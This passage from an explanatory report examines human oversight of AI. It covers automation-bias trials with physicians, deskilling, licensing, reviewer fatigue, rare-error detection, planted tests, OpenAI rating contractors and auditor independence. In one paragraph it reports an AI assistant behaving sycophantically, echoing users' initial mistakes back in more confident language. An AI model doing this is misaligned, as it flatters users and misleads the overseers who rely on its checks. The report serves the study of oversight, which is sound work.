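Most organisations train their staff in AI literacy instead, meaning a general understanding of what AI systems can do and how they go wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 that tested how well people with this kind of training cope when a language model gives them bad advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

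Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other half. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in half the cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
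|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole difference comes from the three cases with flawed advice, and the physicians' leading diagnosis was correct only about 62% of the time on those. Using the tool was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

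This trial can't show whether the AI-literacy course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or just as badly. The trial does show that physicians were still open to serious errors after 20 hours of training, including instruction in critical evaluation. The errors in the trial were far more common than a good model's would be, although rarer errors might well be harder to catch.

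*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial by the same research group, tested cues shown to physicians while they made a diagnosis. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating derived from three other language models and shown with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

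This suggests that people who had been trained could still benefit from a warning about the particular case. The trial presented the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also be misleading if the three other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. A deployer that adopts it also has one more system to oversee.

### Why literacy and error detection may differ

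A general warning that language models make mistakes probably has a different effect from practice on real errors. The warning may simply make a doctor more willing to object. Practice with feedback can improve her ability to tell wrong advice from right advice (d′), because she learns what a wrong answer looks like in her own field. The physicians in the 2025 trial knew that ChatGPT could be wrong, but they needed to recognize when it was wrong about a particular patient.

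People also seem to be poor judges of whether AI has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a pilot in which 185 medical students had a lecture on AI and then used it on practice cases. After using the AI, 65 students became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than did students whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether the change was an improvement. The students gained on average, which is a reason to keep AI in their training, but trainees' own impressions can't replace feedback on whether they were right.

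*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI-literacy intervention on people who ranked items by their usefulness in a survival scenario with help from an AI assistant. The intervention had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. The assistant's advice was worse when it repeated more of the user's initial mistakes. An overseer who tells a chatbot her first impression and then asks it to check may get her own error back in more confident language. General courses may miss this risk, so training should teach overseers to form their own view first and keep it out of the prompt.

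Some short courses do change behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Two days before a set of science exercises, 76 of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. They also practised predicting whether a prompt would work, evaluating the answer and revising the prompt. The other 40 did the exercises without the workshop. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

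The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9%. They were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were correct, and they scored modestly higher on the exercise. Some of this was general scepticism, since they also accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%). Calculated from these averages, d′, which measures the ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, was about 0.6 in the workshop group and 0.4 in the other, but that difference could be due to chance.

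The participants were teenagers doing homework-style problems, and Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual pupils at random. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Still, two hours of instruction had a visible effect two days later, which is encouraging. The practical exercises may well explain the effect, although the study had no group that received only the lecture.

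The same pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the system or how well they scored. This is awkward for employers, because a questionnaire is the cheapest way to show that a course worked. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), for example, people who role-played a language model going through its training rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group. That is a decent improvement in how much people believe they know, but to find out whether they catch more errors, an employer has to test them on material that contains errors.

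### Losing the skill to work without AI

An overseer who passes every test on her first day may later get worse at the task she oversees because the AI does most of it. If she does, she loses the ability to notice when the AI is wrong and to take over when it fails.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence from medicine. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors used AI for only some patients. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

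That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI use caused the drop, the doctors missed adenomas in roughly one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

But the study was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The detection rate with AI was also only about 25%, lower than before the tool arrived. Since randomised trials have generally found that such tools increase detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The researchers still found a decline after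 adjusting for some differences between patients, but no adjustment can fully rule out these explanations. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

Few other studies can settle whether using AI causes deskilling. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that the literature it covered rarely discussed deskilling and had not systematically followed clinicians over time to measure it.

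People in aviation have worried for longer about automation eroding skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that were normally automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a bad sign for AI oversight, because most of an overseer's work is mental work of this kind.

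The obvious remedy is regular practice without the machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly manually when conditions are suitable. A hospital could similarly hide the AI's result on, say, one scan in ten until the radiologist has recorded her own reading. She would stay in practice, the hospital could measure her unaided skill, and the patient would still benefit from the AI's result. In a colonoscopy, the doctor has to decide as the camera moves, so the AI would have to stay off for the whole examination. Some patients might then lose a real benefit, so the hospital should leave it on for those at highest risk.

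Nobody knows how much unaided practice is enough, because trials don't seem to have compared different amounts. To monitor the results, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. For a team of 19, that is 43 per doctor, which is too few to show whether any one doctor is getting worse, so the hospital could track only the team's average. A test on cases with known answers would give an earlier warning, because it can contain far more abnormal cases than a normal working week.

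### Licences and auditor certificates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one of the strictest licensing systems for people who supervise automated machinery. Only licence holders and supervised trainees may operate a commercial reactor's controls. Applicants take a written exam, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test in which they must recognise and handle simulated faults. The licence is valid for a particular plant and lasts six years.

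After first passing, operators take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam at least every two years, as part of a continuous requalification programme. To keep a licence active, they must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before working alone again. These rules account for skills fading over time, which most AI training plans do not.

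This takes a lot of labour. Suppose the 25-seat control room from the staffing example adopted a nuclear-style rota in which one overseer in six is always in training. If this came on top of the training already accounted for in the figure of 30 desk hours per week, that figure would fall to 25, and the control room would need 168 employees instead of 140. A company would have trouble justifying the extra staff for a customer-support chatbot, but perhaps not for a system that controls part of a power grid.

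ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, applies to organisations rather than individual overseers. It sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Among other things, these bodies must show that their audit teams are competent and that they allow enough time for each audit. A certificate means that an auditor found the company's management system in order, but doesn't establish that its AI is accurate or that its overseers catch errors.

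According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, spent several days at one of its centres, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry's guidance. The audit gives useful assurance that the training happens as Waymo describes it, but a measured error rate for the people who completed it would be more informative.

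Individuals can earn certificates such as ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, launched it in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions on AI governance, the operation of AI systems and audit methods.

| Scheme | Who it qualifies | What it tests | Whether holders judge better |
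|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear operator licence | A person, for a particular plant | Knowledge, and performance on simulated faults | No fair comparison, since unlicensed people can't do the job |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A body that certifies companies' AI management | The competence of its auditors and the way it runs audits | Apparently not studied |
| ISACA's AI audit certificate | An experienced auditor | Knowledge, through multiple-choice questions | Apparently not studied |

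Knowledge of the field is a sensible minimum for an auditor, and an exam can measure it cheaply. But airport screeners' scores on a multiple-choice test of the rules were only weakly related to their ability to recognise weapons, and something similar could be true of auditors. ISACA or a large client could find out by giving certified and uncertified auditors with similar experience the same company records, with known faults hidden in them, and comparing their hit rates and false-alarm rates. Until then, employers should probably treat the certificate as evidence of study and test holders' judgement themselves before trusting it.

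### What the AI Act requires now

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act already applies. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI systems had sufficient AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had to help staff develop that literacy rather than ensure a particular level. The duty isn't limited to high-risk systems, and it doesn't prescribe an exam, a certificate or a number of hours.

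A company could probably satisfy Article 4 with a course like the one the physicians took, or a shorter one. That wouldn't necessarily satisfy Article 26, which will require overseers of high-risk systems to have the competence and training for that specific job. In its guide to Article 14, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists "Awareness. Forced error" among the measures for achieving human oversight. The guide isn't legally binding, but a deployer that rehearses errors with its overseers now will have test results, not just attendance records, to show when Article 26 takes effect.

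## Running the shifts and checking the reviewers' work

A certificate shows that an overseer could catch errors on the day of the test. The number she catches in the sixth hour of a night shift also depends on how her employer arranges the work, and the employer can only learn that number by checking her reviews.

### Length of watch and fatigue

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and within half an hour they began to miss more of them. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is the main reason to keep monitoring periods short. When X-ray images arrive continuously, EU aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of review at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. Screeners can search bags by hand during those 10 minutes, so the time needn't be wasted.

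Someone who watches a live feed of an AI agent's actions is in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers. Most remote assistants are not, because the vehicle alerts them when it needs help. They are more likely to suffer from long hours, night work and monotony. Four companies described their shifts and fatigue rules in their replies to Senator Markey:

| Company | Shift and breaks | If an assistant is tired | Limits on distraction |
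|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night; lunch and other breaks away from the workstation | Can report it and take time off, with a ban on retaliation | Restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, daytime; 10 minutes off per 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch | Stops at once if she or a manager thinks she should; no discipline | Phones out of reach; no general web browsing |
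| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work; two 15-minute breaks and 30 minutes for lunch | May stop if she reports it; drowsiness on duty can lead to dismissal | Software detects inattention |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including a 9 PM to 6 AM shift; breaks by logging out | Logs out, and software gives her requests to others | No personal electronics on the operations floor |

(Motional, Nuro and Zoox gave no shift lengths.)

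Tesla's rule gives assistants mixed incentives. An assistant who says she is tired is allowed to stop work, but if someone else notices first, she may lose her job. This encourages her to speak up early, but also to hide her tiredness if she has already spoken up twice that month. May Mobility's promise not to discipline anyone seems better, although it still relies on people to recognise their own fatigue. The company also makes assistants answer a questionnaire before every shift about whether they are rested and sober. I doubt the questionnaire catches many people who need the day's pay, but a manager also assesses them.

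None of the replies shows that its rules work. The companies log their assistants' interactions, so they could compare accuracy in the first and last hours of a shift. The comparison would be particularly useful for Aurora. If its assistants made twice as many mistakes after the tenth hour, the case for shorter shifts would be strong, even though they would complicate the rota.

### Time per case and escalation

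Motional judges its assistants partly by how long they take to connect and resolve a request, and Waymo measures both correctness and handling time. Speed matters when a car is blocking a lane, but a reviewer who can easily see her handling time but rarely learns what she missed will probably become faster and less careful. An employer can set a more realistic time allowance per case by timing good reviewers on a mix of known errors and correct outputs. Their average time would be too short an allowance, because about half of all cases might take longer.

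Reviewers need a way to escalate difficult cases. Tesla's assistants first send advice or simple commands, and may take direct control of the car only when everything else has failed. Motional has supervisors on site to handle escalated cases. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays stopped in a safe state and the company may send someone to it. The safe state makes escalation practical, because a reviewer is more likely to ask for help if she knows that nothing bad will happen while she waits. A hospital could similarly hold a disputed AI report until a senior radiologist has read it, unless the patient's care depends on an immediate answer.

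Senior staff also need time to handle escalated cases. If a reviewer handles 20 cases an hour and escalates 5% of them, she sends one case an hour to a senior colleague. At 15 minutes each, cases from four such reviewers would fill the senior colleague's entire day, and a queue would start to form. An employer that wants reviewers to escalate more should add senior staff first, or reviewers will learn that asking for help only creates a delay.

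### What the work feels like

Badly arranged oversight can be unpleasant for the overseers, as 2025 workshops on overseeing an AI grader showed. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 12 participants each had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most first tried to regrade the answers in full, for which they had far too little time. Participants described feeling frustrated, bored, tired or useless, and they disagreed about who was responsible for errors.

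Participants' goals affected how they felt about the job. One participant looked for answers the AI had scored too highly, and felt bad about lowering students' marks. Another in the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience. An employer can use this by telling reviewers whom they are protecting and showing them what their corrections achieved.

The participants then designed their own interfaces. Two groups left out the "accept" button so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to grade every test, and one group separated finding errors from fixing them. Others added reminders to take breaks and ways to share strange answers with colleagues. Without an "accept" button, however, there is less evidence that anyone looked at a given test. One participant wanted to start with the answers about which the AI was least confident, but a reviewer who never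 gets past those will miss the errors the AI makes confidently. One group wanted a dancing penguin to represent the AI, but according to the study, a human-like assistant may bias the people who are meant to check it.

The study links these wishes to a model of job design in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. This seems sensible, but the workshops didn't measure whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors.

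### Psychological harm

The material that content moderators review can harm them. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US lawsuit by moderators who said that violent and abusive posts had given them post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. In a later court case in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content. The settlement didn't establish that the work caused the illness, and people who join a lawsuit may be worse affected than their colleagues. So these cases are good evidence of serious harm, but not of how common it is.

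Raters of AI answers can suffer from the pace as well as the content. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of a woman who rated Google's AI products for GlobalLogic. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. She said the pressure led to anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer offered no mental health support.

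Less is known about remedies. The Facebook settlement included counselling and viewing tools that mute the sound and show videos in black and white. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, two researchers at Google, reported in 2019 that greyscale images reduced the emotional impact on reviewers, while full blurring made the work harder. Greyscale is fairly cheap to add, but their finding doesn't show that it prevents PTSD over years of exposure. It might also hide details that moderators need, such as blood, so platforms should check moderators' accuracy with and without it. Platforms can also limit the hours each person spends on the worst material and let people decline a category without losing pay. These measures seem worth taking even without proof that they work.

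### Why people miss rare errors

Even a rested and willing reviewer is more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the search task with which Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated this. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

This differs from the vigilance decrement, which involves brief signals that an inattentive person can miss for good. An image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, so she could always look for longer. But eye-tracking research described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that when targets are rare, people look directly at fewer objects and are quicker to say that nothing is there.

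Later experiments have confirmed the main finding. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of images contained a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) barely changed. Professionals were apparently no less affected than novices.

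The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals reject unimpressive results. Over half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2% to 5% of images contained a target, so there is less evidence about an AI system that errs once in a thousand cases.

This reluctance is partly rational. A slightly odd output deserves suspicion if half of a tool's outputs are wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the same oddity is probably harmless, and a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let it through. But missing a brain bleed is much worse than asking for an unnecessary second look, so employers can try rewarding the catches that matter most. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect in a laboratory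 task.

Most other remedies have had disappointing results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes how people in that experiment searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, interspersed with ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained one. Their miss rate for the rare targets was then no higher than at 50% prevalence, but they raised more false alarms. Two later studies, with cytologists and baggage screeners, found that bursts also improved d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. The benefit seems to wear off after a few dozen images.

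When errors are rare, feedback after every case can make a reviewer even more reluctant to object, because nearly all of it confirms that she was right to approve. Caruso and colleagues found a significantly larger shift in this direction in studies that gave this kind of feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broadened their definition of a category as examples of it became rarer. A moderator who sees fewer and fewer hateful posts might likewise begin to remove merely rude ones. It seems best to concentrate feedback on practice sessions and test cases, where errors are common enough to keep reviewers alert.

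### Planted tests

A planted test is a case with a known answer that an employer inserts into normal work. For example, airport software projects fictional threats into X-rays of real bags. After the screener flags or clears the bag, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional, so nobody detains the passenger.

Suppose a hospital does the same with 50 faulty AI readings and a radiologist catches 40. Her measured hit rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so by chance either a mediocre reviewer or an excellent one could get this score. The hospital therefore shouldn't rank her above a colleague who caught 37 out of 50. If she caught 160 out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

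A reviewer who checks outputs for 30 hours a week at 3 minutes each sees 600 cases a week. If six of those contain planted errors, it takes over eight weeks to collect 50 results. It takes much less time to detect a reviewer who approves everything, because someone who normally catches 80% of errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about once in 3,000 runs of five.

The employer should also include correct outputs that experts have checked, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. It has to make sure that no planted error can take effect, for example by having the software withdraw the error as soon as the reviewer has decided. Planting a false request from a live robotaxi would be reckless, so operators have to use recordings.

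The main weakness of planted errors is that they may be cruder than the system's own, which would make the measured hit rate too high. *Individual differences* cites miss rates of up to 95% for baggage screening. That figure comes from undercover tests in which US investigators tried to carry mock weapons through checkpoints, so it covers the whole checkpoint as well as the reading of X-rays. An employer could similarly ask an outside team to try to get a bad output past its reviewers without warning anyone on the shift.

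Planting errors also makes errors more common, which might itself reduce misses. Chen and Howe tested this in the laboratory. One group of searchers worked under the double-reading system that breast screening uses in the Australian state of Victoria. In the other group, only one person saw each image, and searchers spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. These searchers took longer to decide that nothing was there (an average of 23 seconds in the first experiment, compared with 14). But in the second, more realistic experiment, both hits and false alarms rose, and d′ stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to take the method to a clinical trial, but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

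The experiments were small and the searchers weren't radiologists, but the results suggest that planting errors makes people more willing to object without making them better at telling good outputs from bad. Making 44% of cases faulty would also take a lot of planted errors. If 1% of the 600 weekly cases were already faulty, an employer would have to add about 460, increasing the workload by more than three-quarters.

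### What a second reviewer adds

The obvious alternative is to have two people check each case, as the AI Act will generally require for face-recognition matches. Two people who each miss 20% of errors jointly miss 4% if their misses are independent, but more if the same errors tend to fool them both. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is each person's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 100 errors, the first reviewer catches 80. The second catches another 16 if their misses are independent, but only 8 if they correlate at 0.5. The employer pays for the second reviewer's full shift in both cases.

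When targets are rare, two reviewers' misses may be highly correlated. Chen and Howe report that when Wolfe and colleagues had two people search the same images, the pair missed as many targets as the better of the two did alone. *Errors in visual search* suggests that the correlation depends on the kind of error. People seem to miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look can catch them, but they miss faint targets more consistently. A second reviewer is therefore probably least useful for the subtle errors that worry employers most.

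Reviewing in pairs also requires a rule for disagreements. If either reviewer can block an output, false alarms nearly double. Victoria's breast-screening service instead sends disagreements to a third radiologist. A third reviewer removes many false alarms, but also overrules some of the correct catches that the second reviewer added. If all three work independently and each catches 80% of errors, this system catches about 90%, compared with 96% if either of the first two could block. If the first two reviewers' judgments have a correlation of 0.5, it catches about 85%.

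An employer can make the two reviewers' misses somewhat less correlated. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's verdict or, if the task allows, the AI's. People with different training may also miss different things. To check whether this has worked, the employer can give both reviewers the same 100 planted errors. If their misses are independent, about four errors should get past both.

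### What an override means when errors are rare

Suppose an AI system makes errors in 1% of its outputs, and a reviewer has an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Overridden | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

She has reduced the number of errors that get through from 100 to 20, but only 80 of her 575 overrides, about 14%, are right. A manager who looked at a sample of them might conclude that she is bad at her job, or that the hospital would be better off without her. The 495 false alarms are probably worth it if each takes two minutes of a colleague's time, but perhaps not if each delays an operation.

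For half of her overrides to be right, she would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, which is very hard to achieve. Escalation is more realistic. Suppose all 575 overrides go to a senior colleague who has the same hit and false-alarm rates and whose mistakes are independent of hers. He confirms 64 of the real errors and about 25 of the false alarms, so about 72% of the final overrides are right. But he also wrongly approves 16 outputs that she had correctly rejected, so employers should reserve this second step for cases where a false alarm has serious consequences.

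Managers also have to be careful how they react to mistaken overrides. If six out of seven of a reviewer's overrides are mistaken and managers question her about each mistake, she will object less often. Her overrides will then look more accurate while more errors get through. Judging her by her hit rate and false-alarm rate on planted tests is fairer.

### Signs that nobody is really checking

Review is nominal when someone signs off on outputs without examining them. The records may contain signs of this, but any of these signs can be misleading.

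Near-total approval is the best-known sign that a reviewer isn't really checking outputs. The reviewer in the table approves about 94% of outputs, while a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. So a 99% approval rate could come from the best reviewer on the team or from someone who rejects an occasional output to appear attentive. The rate is more informative if it stays the same after a bad software update makes errors more common.

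Nobody can read a ten-page summary in four seconds, so a log full of such times is good evidence that the reviewer didn't try. But an expert may reject an obviously broken output at a glance, and a reviewer who leaves the window open during a break will look thorough. Implausible speed can also be the employer's fault, as with the rater who had five minutes to check a video of up to three hours. Setting a minimum time per case isn't much of a solution, since Wolfe and colleagues found that longer searches didn't reduce misses in a difficult task.

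Identical comments may mean that a reviewer is pasting the same sentence into every form, that the system keeps making the same mistake, or that the employer supplies standard wording so it can count faults. A reviewer can also have a chatbot write a different comment each time without having read anything.

These signs help the employer decide whose work to examine more closely. To find out whether a reviewer is checking the cases, the employer still needs to plant tests or have an experienced colleague review the same cases without seeing the reviewer's answers.

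### The OpenAI contractors

In September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published two reports on the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading users' real conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Reviewers judge, for example, whether an answer is sycophantic or makes the chatbot sound human. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the job reportedly pays over $50 an hour. One reviewer described it as "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

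The second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), is about contractors who had let AI do their work. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. All three said reviewers may not use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One claimed to see it "all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor had felt no joy in the job and "just needed a little boost".

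Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Raters who ask a chatbot which answer is better will tend to repeat its mistakes. If two raters ask the same chatbot, their misses could correlate almost perfectly, and paying for the second rating would add very little.

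On OpenAI's projects, some contractors check other contractors' work. One document forbids these reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Instead, they look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation software.

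The ban on detectors is probably wise. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 contractors use AI, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 800 people and wrongly flag 450, so over a third of the accusations would be false. Reviewers who look for em dashes also have hit and false-alarm rates, but nobody has published them. According to one contractor, when colleagues post an example in a chat channel and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. That may be because most suspicions are correct, or because people who spend all day looking for AI start to see it where it isn't. The employer could test this by giving reviewers a mix of comments that people wrote under supervision and comments from a chatbot.

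A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst one. The report doesn't link this contractor's ratings to OpenAI. The contractor doubted that doing this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too, but told 404 Media that it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

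The effect of a dishonest rater depends on how many people rate the same answers. Suppose three people each choose the better of two answers, the majority wins, and honest raters are right 80% of the time, independently of each other. Three honest raters then reach the right result about 90% of the time. If one of them chooses at random instead, accuracy falls to 80%, the same as a single honest rater, though the client is paying for three people. If one of them tries to pick the worse answer, and is as good at recognising it as an honest rater, accuracy falls to about 70%.

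Raters who guess are fairly easy to catch. If each contractor rates 20 pairs with a known better answer and has to get at least 14 right, about 91% of honest raters will pass, but only about 6% of those who guess. A saboteur will almost certainly fail. But someone who uses a good chatbot may pass easily, so a company also needs test pairs that chatbots tend to get wrong and careful people get right. It would have to replace these whenever a new model could answer them correctly.

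## Keeping outside auditors independent of the companies they audit

OpenAI can plant test pairs to catch a contractor who guesses, but it also decides what happens to the results. An outside auditor reports to someone outside the company, and she is independent if her pay, job and career prospects don't depend on what she finds. That independence is hard to arrange because the company controls the systems she has to examine and employs the staff who understand them. In many industries, it also pays her.

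### Six choices that affect independence

Whoever sets up an audit has to settle six things, in roughly this order:

1. Who selects the auditor? A company that selects its own can pick a lenient one, and the other auditors will notice which kind gets hired.
2. Who pays? A fixed fee from a common fund gives her less reason to please the company than a contract it can decline to renew.
3. What may she see? If the company chooses the records and the interviewees, she can be completely honest and still miss the problem.
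4. Who controls publication? A company may need to remove trade secrets from a report, but the same right can let it remove bad news.
5. How long does the posting last? In her first month she will miss things that she would notice after a year, but after ten years she may be inspecting her friends.
6. Which jobs may she take next? An auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be agreeable. Under US law, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year.

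The first two choices matter because of repeat business. An auditor who has found a fault gains by hiding it if

q × V > b × L

where q is the extra chance of losing the client after an honest report, V is the profit she expects from that client in future, b is the chance that someone discovers a false report, and L is what discovery would cost her. Suppose future work is worth $100,000 and honesty adds 30% to the chance of losing it, so an honest report costs her $30,000 on average. If only 5% of false reports come to light and each costs her $200,000, a false one costs $10,000. (All of these figures are invented.) A lottery that assigns auditors to companies would bring q down to zero. Checks that caught a fifth of false reports would raise the cost of lying to $40,000. Either change would be enough here to make honesty pay.

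If honest audit firms keep losing clients, the firms that remain will tend to behave as if they had made this calculation, even though few auditors make it consciously.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports the best causal evidence, from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state already required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm measured pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and the results went to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the audit firm.

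The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. A lottery left about half of them under the old system, and the rest got a new one with several changes at once:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors, so no money came directly from the plant;
- the fee was fixed in advance, at a level that covered the cost of measuring properly;
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements (back-checks);
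- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were making up numbers so that plants would pass.

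Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, according to a separate survey at the end of the experiment. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. That makes sense if the regulator mainly punishes extreme violations, because those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report.

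The experiment can't show which of the changes caused the result. Random assignment removed the threat of losing the client and back-checks raised the risk of getting caught, and in the example above either would have been enough. The higher fee may have mattered too, since an auditor can't take proper samples for less than they cost. A government that can afford only one of these reforms therefore has to guess which to choose. Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment part of its audit rules, which suggests it found the method workable.

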